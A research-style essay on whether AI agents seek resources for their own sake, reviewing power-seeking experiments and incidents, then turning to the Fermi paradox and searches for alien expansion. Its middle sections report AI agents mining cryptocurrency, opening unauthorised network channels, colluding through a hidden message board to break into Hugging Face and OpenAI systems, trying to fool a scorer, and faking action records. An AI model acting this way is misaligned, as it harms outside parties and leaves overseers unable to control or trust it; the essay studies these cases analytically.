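Newer experiments test whether models in realistic computer systems take more than their tasks require. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm and Wei (2026) had leading models work as system administrators and looked for five kinds of power-seeking, including acquiring unnecessary resources. After correcting the automatic ratings with human judgements, they estimated rates of power-seeking from 0 to about 5%, depending on the model. When they explicitly prompted models to seek power, their method detected it every time.

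The check shows that the method can detect blatant power-seeking, but habitually reserving slightly too much memory would be much harder to spot. The estimates also combine all five kinds of behaviour. An agent that values resources for their own sake would be expected to take more than a task requires, but taking more could also be a sensible precaution or a misjudgement of what the task needs. Azarm and Wei found other problems more pronounced, such as exploiting loopholes in a task and resisting changes to its goal.

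Instructions can change a model's behaviour by far more than any of these rates. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) tested Qwen3 models for behaviours such as avoiding shutdown and copying themselves. Qwen3-30B Instruct showed such behaviour in 81.69% of cases when a short addition to the prompt encouraged it, and in 2.82% when the addition discouraged it. The test therefore probably measured mostly whether the model followed its prompt. The result gives only weak support to Turner's prediction that AI agents are unusually easy to steer towards power, since this model was just as easy to steer away from it.

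Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko designed the experiment in *Instrumental Choices* (2026) to separate some of these explanations. They gave ten models seven office-like tasks, each with an approved procedure and a shortcut. In one task, the model had to prevent a budget shortfall and could move credits from another team without the required approval. In another, it could submit a computing job through a more privileged account that wasn't assigned to it. Each model did each task three times in each of eight conditions, for 1,680 runs.

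Models took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%). Two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of these cases, so the overall rate is a poor estimate for any particular model. Making the approved procedure impossible to complete, which left only the forbidden shortcut, had the largest effect. It raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points over the ordinary condition, or about 33 more cases in 210 runs. Telling models that success was critical had no comparable effect.

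This pattern fits seeking resources as a means much better than seeking them as an end. A model that wanted another team's credits for their own sake would have a reason to take them whether or not it could finish the task properly. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues say that their label describes the action and doesn't attribute a cause to it. Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test, although the realistic tasks were meant to reduce that problem.

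Two of the experiment's conditions come close to outcome devaluation. Both allow the shortcut, but it helps with the task in only one. A model that took it equally often in both would resemble the overtrained rats, or an agent that valued the resource for itself. But since the shortcut is allowed, a model might also take it out of curiosity or because it read the permission as a suggestion. Each model has only 21 runs per condition, so a model that took a useless resource 5% of the time would have about a one in three chance of never taking it in those runs.

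Researchers could test what training contributes by training two copies of the same model, one on tasks where extra computing power usually helps and the other on similar tasks where it never does. They could then offer both copies computing power, with a small penalty for taking it, in a new task where it is clearly useless. If the first copy took more and made an effort to find new ways to get it, that would be much better evidence that training can turn a means into an end.

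## Incidents in which AI agents took resources they were not given

A few AI agents have taken computing power, credentials or access that nobody gave them. An experimenter can test whether an agent seeks a resource for its own sake by making the resource useless and seeing whether the agent still pursues it. Investigators of these incidents had to infer motives afterward from logs and, in one case, from the reasoning the agents wrote down as they worked.

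### Cryptocurrency mining during training

ROME is a language-model agent for programming and other computer tasks, which a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba trained with reinforcement learning. *Let It Flow* (2025), the team's paper, reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic typical of cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn digital money by performing calculations. The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside intruder. But the alerts recurred over several training runs, at times that matched episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The team found in the logs that the agent had started the steps that led to the traffic.

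The agent had diverted graphics processors from training to mining cryptocurrency. It had also opened an unauthorised channel to an outside computer, which the team considered the most striking instance. The agent had not been asked to do either, and its tasks did not require it. *Let It Flow* calls these actions "instrumental side effects" of using tools under reinforcement learning. That phrase is hard to interpret, because an instrumental action serves some goal, while a side effect may not, and the team names no goal that mining would have served.

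Journalists have suggested other explanations. *Alibaba-Linked AI Agent ROME Attempts Crypto Mining and Network Tunnelling During Training* (Oramas, 2026) says that ROME apparently worked out that more computing power and money would help it complete its tasks, though the team doesn't say this in its description of the incident. SlashGear's *A Rogue AI Agent Started Mining Crypto, Which Left Scientists Concerned* argues that ROME was only trying out actions that its environment allowed and wasn't trying to mine. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* likewise describes the mining as a side effect of training, not a conscious decision.

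Oramas's explanation seems weak to me, because mined coins help with a programming task only if the agent can collect and spend them before the task ends. Pure trial and error is also unlikely, since setting up a miner requires a series of correct commands. However, a language model was probably trained on many examples of people installing miners, and it could repeat the steps out of something like habit rather than to get the coins.

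The team doesn't report how much computing power was diverted or where any coins went, and it quotes none of the agent's reasoning. Those details would help to settle this. The agent was mining as a means if it tried to spend the coins on something useful for its task, but it would look more like Mill's miser if it kept collecting them and never tried to spend any.

Mining alone is weak evidence of an agent's motive, because people can also tell an agent to mine cryptocurrency. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) describes an attack tool that the security company Symantec caught with a decoy AI service. The tool takes over AI models left open to the internet, and the models' owners pay for the computing power. Its operators instructed the model to look for new targets, steal databases and install cryptocurrency miners, for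 up to 100,000 steps without asking for approval. The decoy recorded these instructions but didn't carry them out. A model that carried them out might take far more than ROME did, but only because its operators wanted the money.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The incident with the best evidence about motive happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. OpenAI published a technical report on it that August, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on the same day. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for the AI safety group Redwood Research.

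The test, called ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent has to use to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in worked. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet. Many of the tasks may have been impossible, since 198 of the 898 have never been solved by any model in OpenAI's tests.

Agents stuck on such tasks found a way to leave messages for one another. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They took credentials, private data and four private code repositories, and ran their own commands on 41 of the company's production servers. They used a computing environment that belonged to a customer of another company as a base for the attack.

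By then the agents already had the flags their tasks asked for. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to calculate them without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper that describes the test, and they believed that an automated scorer would review the record of their work and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. They wanted to find out how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, and they hoped that Hugging Face held useful records of earlier runs. Wijk and colleagues conclude that understanding the scorer seems to have been the main motive for the attack, ahead of stealing answers. OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and passed.

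OpenAI emphasizes the search for answers more and says the agents tried to cheat by finding solutions online. The two reports differ on what the agents mainly hoped to find, but both treat the attack as a way to pass the test.

Wijk and colleagues also used AI to label the reasons that 100 agents gave in their written reasoning for joining the attack. These agents all joined at around its busiest hour for recruitment, and each could have several reasons:

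| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program the agent had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

### Why this looks like a means

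Of the 100 agents, 66 wanted infrastructure or credentials and 97 wanted to know about the scorer, so at least 63 wanted both. The overlap doesn't prove that they wanted access in order to learn about the scorer, but it fits that explanation well.

Task difficulty provides better evidence. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among the 22% of tasks that no model had ever solved. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. As in *Instrumental Choices*, this suggests that the agents sought access as a means, because agents that wanted it for its own sake should have looked for it on easy tasks too. However, agents with easy tasks finish sooner and so have less time to find a message board. OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to take part, so time probably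 explains some of the difference.

Some agents also gave up resources when they thought this would help. Several risked or ended their own runs to test ideas for the others, usually when they had little time left or thought the scorer would reject them anyway. One agreed to stop early despite having a very large budget left, reasoning that "our own utility maybe already near zero". An agent that valued its own access as an end in itself would have counted this as a loss, but might still have agreed if it valued the whole group's access.

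An agent that coordinated much of the work on the message board hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the program it had to attack. After other agents looked for a connection and found none, the coordinating agent seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face. This is what one would expect from an agent that wanted access only as a means. However, the coordinating agent's record ends shortly afterwards, so it may just have run out of time.

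After the incident, OpenAI tested how readily models compromised outside systems during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, using the instructions and software from its commercial coding product could reduce this behaviour more than 100-fold. A strong desire for access for its own sake would probably be harder to suppress, though an agent might also hold back because it suspected that someone was watching.

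### Signs of something less purposeful

Wijk and colleagues report that agents often couldn't say how the attack would help them and joined in the broad hope of finding something interesting to share. Many also joined because others had. One gave its reasons as "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly took part, although agents often recognised that it was outside their task.

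Gwern's comparison with insurance could explain some of this, and some agents did write that general capabilities would benefit the group.

But training may also have made searching for access a habit. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the main model behind the attack and found that the model increasingly probed systems outside its task. Training sometimes rewarded this. In one exercise, an agent had to set a social media post to a particular time, but the interface had no way to do it. The agent searched its surroundings, gave itself full control of the machine, changed the time and received a reward.

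This is close to the process that Turner described, but it doesn't show that the model came to want access for its own sake. A habit of probing whenever a task seems blocked would produce the same behaviour, as would having learned that broken tasks often have hidden solutions. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, because that was outside the scope they had agreed with OpenAI.

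### After the task is over

It would be much more revealing to see an agent keep acquiring resources after it had finished its task and had no further use for them. Some invented numbers show how much more. Suppose an agent that wants access only as a means takes more of it in 90% of cases while its task is unfinished, and in 5% of cases afterwards, by mistake or out of habit. Suppose an agent that wants access for its own sake does so in 95% of cases before and 90% after. Seeing an agent take access during its task then favours the second explanation by a factor of only

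$$\frac{0.95}{0.90} \approx 1.06,$$

while seeing it do so afterwards favours the second explanation by a factor of

$$\frac{0.90}{0.05} = 18.$$

Nobody could observe this in the Hugging Face case, because the test shut each agent down once it submitted an answer. Many of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, also stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because something outside the test ended their runs. Wijk and colleagues don't know whether these agents would have achieved their goals or what they would have done next.

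The closest thing to an unexplained acquisition came on 13 July, when agents obtained administrator credentials for one of OpenAI's internal systems. Wijk and colleagues are not sure whether or how the agents used them. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material the earlier agents had left behind, regained administrator access and spread further through OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI says much more about what these agents did than about why, and the independent investigation did not cover events after 13 July.

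The ROME case could have provided better evidence, since the agent's tasks didn't require mining. But *Let It Flow* doesn't report whether the agent kept mining after finishing a task or worked around any obstacles to mining.

### How much these incidents can show

Developers control most of the evidence. OpenAI chose the dates and agreed on the questions for the independent investigation, could remove non-public information from the report, and limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

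The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 records to examine, most of them extremely long. They left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. It made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. That could make an agent's behaviour look more purposeful than it was, which would favour the conclusion that the agents sought access as a means. The investigators didn't have time to check the labels for the 100 agents carefully. According to The Decoder, METR says that a full investigation, including finding out which training runs reinforced the behaviour, could take weeks or months.

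An agent's written reasoning is useful evidence, but it may leave out a habit or preference that influenced what the agent did. The agents worked hard to falsify the records of their actions, and about 7% of the records contain small faked entries. But they made little effort to disguise their reasoning, apparently because they didn't expect the scorer to read it. This makes the reasoning somewhat more credible than if they had written it for an audience.

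Some incidents are also more likely to be noticed than others. Mining and break-ins set off alarms, but an agent that habitually reserves slightly more memory than it needs probably won't. The frequency of even the conspicuous cases is hard to estimate. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so the 700 attackers were a small minority, but most of the others never found the message board. The ROME team doesn't say how many training episodes involved mining.

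Tests of self-replication don't fill this gap, because researchers typically tell the model to copy itself onto another machine and record how far it gets. The result shows whether the model can spread, which matters for safety, but neither success nor failure shows whether it would try without being told to.

These incidents were all short. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about three days, and even the longest-running agents worked for only days, with an unfinished task the whole time. In a large project, resources could stay useful for years before an agent that wanted them for their own sake behaved differently from one that wanted them only as a means.

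## What the absence of visible expansion in the sky shows

AI agents have existed on Earth for only a few years, but the Milky Way is about ten billion years old, so agents elsewhere could have had plenty of time to expand. In 1975, Michael Hart compared the Galaxy's age with the much shorter time a spacefaring species would need to colonise it, and concluded that humanity is alone in it. If advanced agents commonly arise and expand, astronomers should be able to see some of the results, but so far they have confirmed none. People usually call this puzzle the Fermi paradox.

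### What silence can rule out

Let $N$ be the number of advanced civilisations we would expect to have arisen where we could see them, and let $f$ be the fraction that expand visibly. If civilisations arise and expand independently of one another, the chance of seeing no expansion at all is about

$$e^{-Nf}.$$

| Expected number of civilisations | Fraction that expand visibly | Chance of an empty sky |
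|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10 | Practically zero |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 90% |
| 0.1 | All of them | 90% |

An empty sky is strong evidence against a universe with many civilisations that often expand. But we would be equally likely to see an empty sky if civilisations were common and almost always stayed at home, or if they would all expand but probably don't exist. The empty sky therefore shouldn't change how likely we think one of these two possibilities is relative to the other.

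The fraction $f$ also depends on both whether civilisations expand and whether we would notice if they did. Even if we knew $f$ precisely, we couldn't infer anyone's motive from it, because an agent can expand visibly whether it wants territory for its own sake or as a means.

### Looking for waste heat

Any civilisation that uses a lot of energy has to get rid of it, most naturally as heat. According to *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, this heat should appear as mid-infrared light. In 2015, the third paper in this series reported on about 100,000 galaxies, a thousand times more than the only earlier search of this kind. The team used data from WISE, a space telescope that mapped the whole sky in the infrared. They filtered its catalogue with software, inspected about 76,000 images by eye and kept the 563 reddest sources.

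None of the 100,000 galaxies in the sample turned more than 85% of its starlight into mid-infrared light. Fifty were bright enough that they could be converting more than half, but dust heated by young stars can produce the same glow. If the survey would have detected every galaxy above the 85% mark, this result suggests that fewer than about one galaxy in 33,000 contains a civilisation using that much energy.

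Galaxies are a good place to test Hart's argument, because it implies that a spacefaring species fills its galaxy quickly, so few galaxies should be half full. The limit is loose, though, because a civilisation using a tenth of a galaxy's starlight could easily escape notice among the dust. An agent that wanted territory for its own sake might also claim a galaxy and leave its stars alone, producing hardly any extra heat. These searches are therefore much better at finding agents that want energy in order to use it.

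Other searches look for *Dyson spheres*, hypothetical structures that surround a star and collect its light. *Project Hephaistos* (Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2024) searched about 5 million stars within roughly 1,000 light-years for unexplained heat and found seven candidates. All were small, cool stars, with 7 to 17% of their light apparently coming from something far colder than a star. Follow-up work added three more candidates.

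WISE's images are blurry at these wavelengths, so a dusty galaxy far behind a star can look like heat from the star. *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidate G* (Ren, Garrett and Siemion, 2025) reports that this happened with candidate G. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (Ren, Garrett and colleagues, 2026) then checked the other nine candidates against older images.

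Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in the fourth paper of *Project Hephaistos*, pointed the much sharper James Webb Space Telescope at candidates D and E. Heat from a Dyson sphere would have come from so close to the star that the two would look like a single point. The telescope instead showed a separate galaxy beside each star, and the galaxies' spectra placed them billions of light-years away. By July 2026 the ten candidates stood as follows:

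| Candidates | Evidence that a background galaxy produces the heat |
|---|---|
| D, E | Confirmed with the James Webb Space Telescope |
| G | Confirmed with radio telescopes |
| B, C | Strong |
| A | Suggestive |
| F, H, J | Marginal |
| I | No obvious sign |

This is little reason for hope about candidate I, since the archival check had also found no obvious sign of a galaxy behind candidate D.

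Suazo and colleagues expected background galaxies to explain only two or three of their candidates. They estimated that about 12 stars in a million would have a suitable galaxy close behind them, and applied this rate to the 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at the longer wavelengths. But WISE may have detected a star at those wavelengths only because there was a galaxy behind it. Applying the rate to all 5 million stars gives 60 cases. Zackrisson and colleagues think this is too high, because other checks would have removed many of these cases, but it shows how most of what a search for rare objects finds can be chance alignments.

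### Why a filling universe could still look empty

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, argue that fast-expanding civilisations may already hold much of the universe. They start from the idea that life had to pass through several *hard steps*, each of which would usually take far longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance that a planet completes $n$ hard steps within a time $T$ is proportional to

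$$T^n.$$

If advanced life requires six steps, the middle estimate from the timing of events in Earth's history, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long is a million times as likely to produce it. About 95% of stars outlast the Sun, some by a factor of around 2,000, so most advanced life should appear around these longer-lived stars in the distant future. Humanity would be among roughly the earliest 10% of civilisations even if no planet stayed habitable for more than 10 billion years, and among the earliest 1% if some stay habitable for over a trillion years.

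Hanson and colleagues explain this by arguing that if expanding civilisations will soon occupy all of space, anyone who arises in empty space has to do so before then. In their model, these "loud" civilisations appear at random places, with a probability that rises as a power of time. They all expand at the same speed, visibly change the regions they occupy, and last until another loud civilisation displaces them. The model needs only three numbers. Hanson and colleagues estimate the power from Earth's history and the overall rate from the present date, assuming that humanity's date is typical of when loud civilisations begin.

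The empty sky suggests that if civilisations expand, they do so at close to the speed of light. If a civilisation starts expanding a billion light-years away, its light takes a billion years to get here, ignoring the expansion of space. At half the speed of light, its frontier takes two billion years, so observers here could watch it approach for a billion years. At 99% of the speed of light, they would have only about 10 million years between first seeing it and being overrun. If expansion is very fast, most civilisations that have not yet been overrun will see nothing.

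Hanson and colleagues conclude that loud civilisations expand at more than half the speed of light and already control 40 to 50% of the universe's volume. Our descendants could meet one in about 200 million to 2 billion years. So $f$ could be tiny even if many civilisations expand, because almost any expansion we could have seen would already have reached us.

However, the case for a deadline depends heavily on whether planets around small, long-lived stars can support advanced life. Researchers disagree about this, since such planets may be exposed to flares or lose their atmospheres. If very few of them are habitable, the date when humanity appeared is much less surprising. The estimate of how common loud civilisations are also relies on that single date.

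The model is more informative about *quiet* civilisations, which don't expand, don't last or don't visibly change their surroundings. It estimates the number of loud civilisations separately, so any assumed chance that a quiet one becomes loud limits how many quiet ones there can be. If the power in the model is six, we should expect at least one other quiet civilisation to have ever existed in our galaxy only if there are more than 10,000 quiet ones for every loud one. To expect one to be active there now, the ratio must exceed 10 million, assuming each lasts a million years. Anyone who expects to find neighbours in the Milky Way should therefore think it very unlikely that a civilisation like ours will expand.

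Hanson and colleagues consider individual motives mostly irrelevant to expansion, because selection among colonists favours whoever expands. Their model would work equally well whether agents value territory for its own sake or only as a means.

### Gathering materials now and computing later

In most explanations of how advanced agents could escape notice, expansion is a means to computation, safety or survival. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) suggest in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* that such agents are *aestivating*, or lying dormant through a hot season. An early civilisation would expand quickly, secure its raw materials, and then stay dormant until the universe was colder.

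Like Ćirković and Bradbury's migration to the cold outskirts of the Galaxy, this would exploit the fact that the minimum energy for erasing a bit is proportional to temperature. The radiation that fills space is now at about 3 degrees above absolute zero. In around 1.4 trillion years it should reach its minimum of about $3 \times 10^{-30}$ degrees, and each unit of energy could then erase up to $10^{30}$ times as many bits. At that rate, the mass of the Earth could power more computation than the observable universe could today. The machine they consider more realistic runs at $10^{-8}$ degrees, where each unit of energy could erase about 300 million times as many bits as now.

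The hypothesis requires that some civilisations matured long before ours, expanded widely, solved their internal conflicts, can defend what they hold and choose to wait. Waiting must also be nearly invisible. This is plausible for stars, which radiate away less than 0.1% of their mass over their lifetimes, so a dormant civilisation loses little by letting them shine. But it would have to leave machines on guard to protect its resources and stop impatient newcomers from using them, since even one such newcomer could make itself visible. The same problem arises for civilisations with modest goals that stay at home, since they do nothing to stop others from expanding.

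Sandberg and colleagues describe information processing as useful for nearly any goal, though not necessarily a final goal itself. They also argue that an agent that wanted as much matter as possible in one connected region would need to pull galaxies together before cosmic expansion separated them. In the best case, this could multiply the mass available to a supercluster by about 2,700, but the effort would be extremely bright. Since astronomers see nothing like it, Sandberg and colleagues conclude that any sleeping civilisations nearby probably either care little about matter beyond their own galaxy or supercluster, or value distant outcomes without needing contact between them. The empty sky is therefore evidence against the goal of gathering as much matter as possible around home, but it doesn't show whether an agent has modest local goals or goals that don't depend on location.

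*Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (Bennett, Hanson and Riedel, 2019) disputes the physics of that hypothesis. Erasing a bit moves disorder somewhere else. Waiting for the universe to cool helps only if that disorder has to go into the background radiation, but today's universe is full of hot and cold objects that could absorb it. A civilisation can run an engine between two of these objects, use the work to erase bits, and put the disorder into the colder one. The number of bits it can erase this way depends on how far the objects are from equilibrium with each other, not on the temperature of empty space.

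They conclude that a civilisation gains nothing by waiting before it controls all the matter it can reach and has brought that matter to a single temperature. Until then, the cooling of the universe gives it an additional reason to expand, since even inert matter could enclose some of today's warm radiation for use when space is colder. They admit that their model simplifies cosmology, but the objection still seems strong. If agents that want computation can start now without losing anything later, their wish to compute doesn't explain why we see no expansion.

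### Turning inward and sending small probes

The futurist John Smart's *transcension hypothesis* proposes that advanced civilisations move inward, towards ever denser and more efficient computation, rather than outward. Like Ćirković's city-state, such a civilisation would care about what it can compute, and distant territory would be a poor means to that end. The hypothesis explains the absence of visible expansion only if almost every civilisation makes the same choice.

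Ivliev (2026) replies in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* that a civilisation could do nearly all its thinking in one compact place and still expand by sending out small probes carrying archives, genomes and tools. A 10-kilogram probe moving at 1% of the speed of light has about as much kinetic energy as a large power station produces in half a day, and it could cross the Galaxy in about 10 million years.

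Ivliev lists six reasons to send such probes: survival, preserving knowledge, science, preserving life, backup computing, and keeping options open. None of them requires a desire for territory as such. He reduces the decision to the condition

$$pV > c,$$

where $p$ is the chance of a catastrophe that would destroy a civilisation without backups, $V$ is the value of what the backups would save, and $c$ is what the probes take from its other projects. Because $c$ is so small, he thinks even a slight risk of catastrophe justifies sending them.

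The formula leaves out the danger that distant copies turn on their founder. That danger could outweigh the benefit of the backups even if the probes take almost no resources to build. Ivliev expects civilisations to manage it with limited copying and regular audits, which would also help keep expansion hard to detect.

Ivliev's main explanation for the Fermi paradox, however, is that stable civilisations with self-extending, AI-run industry in space probably never arose close enough to reach us, rather than that they stay quiet. He argues that at least some of them would have sent probes. The waste-heat surveys can't test this, since a few small machines around a star would add almost nothing to its infrared light. He suggests searching the Moon, the asteroids and stable orbits in the solar system, where an inactive probe could survive for a very long time. Few people have looked there,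 so the lack of any known probe is still weak evidence that none ever came.
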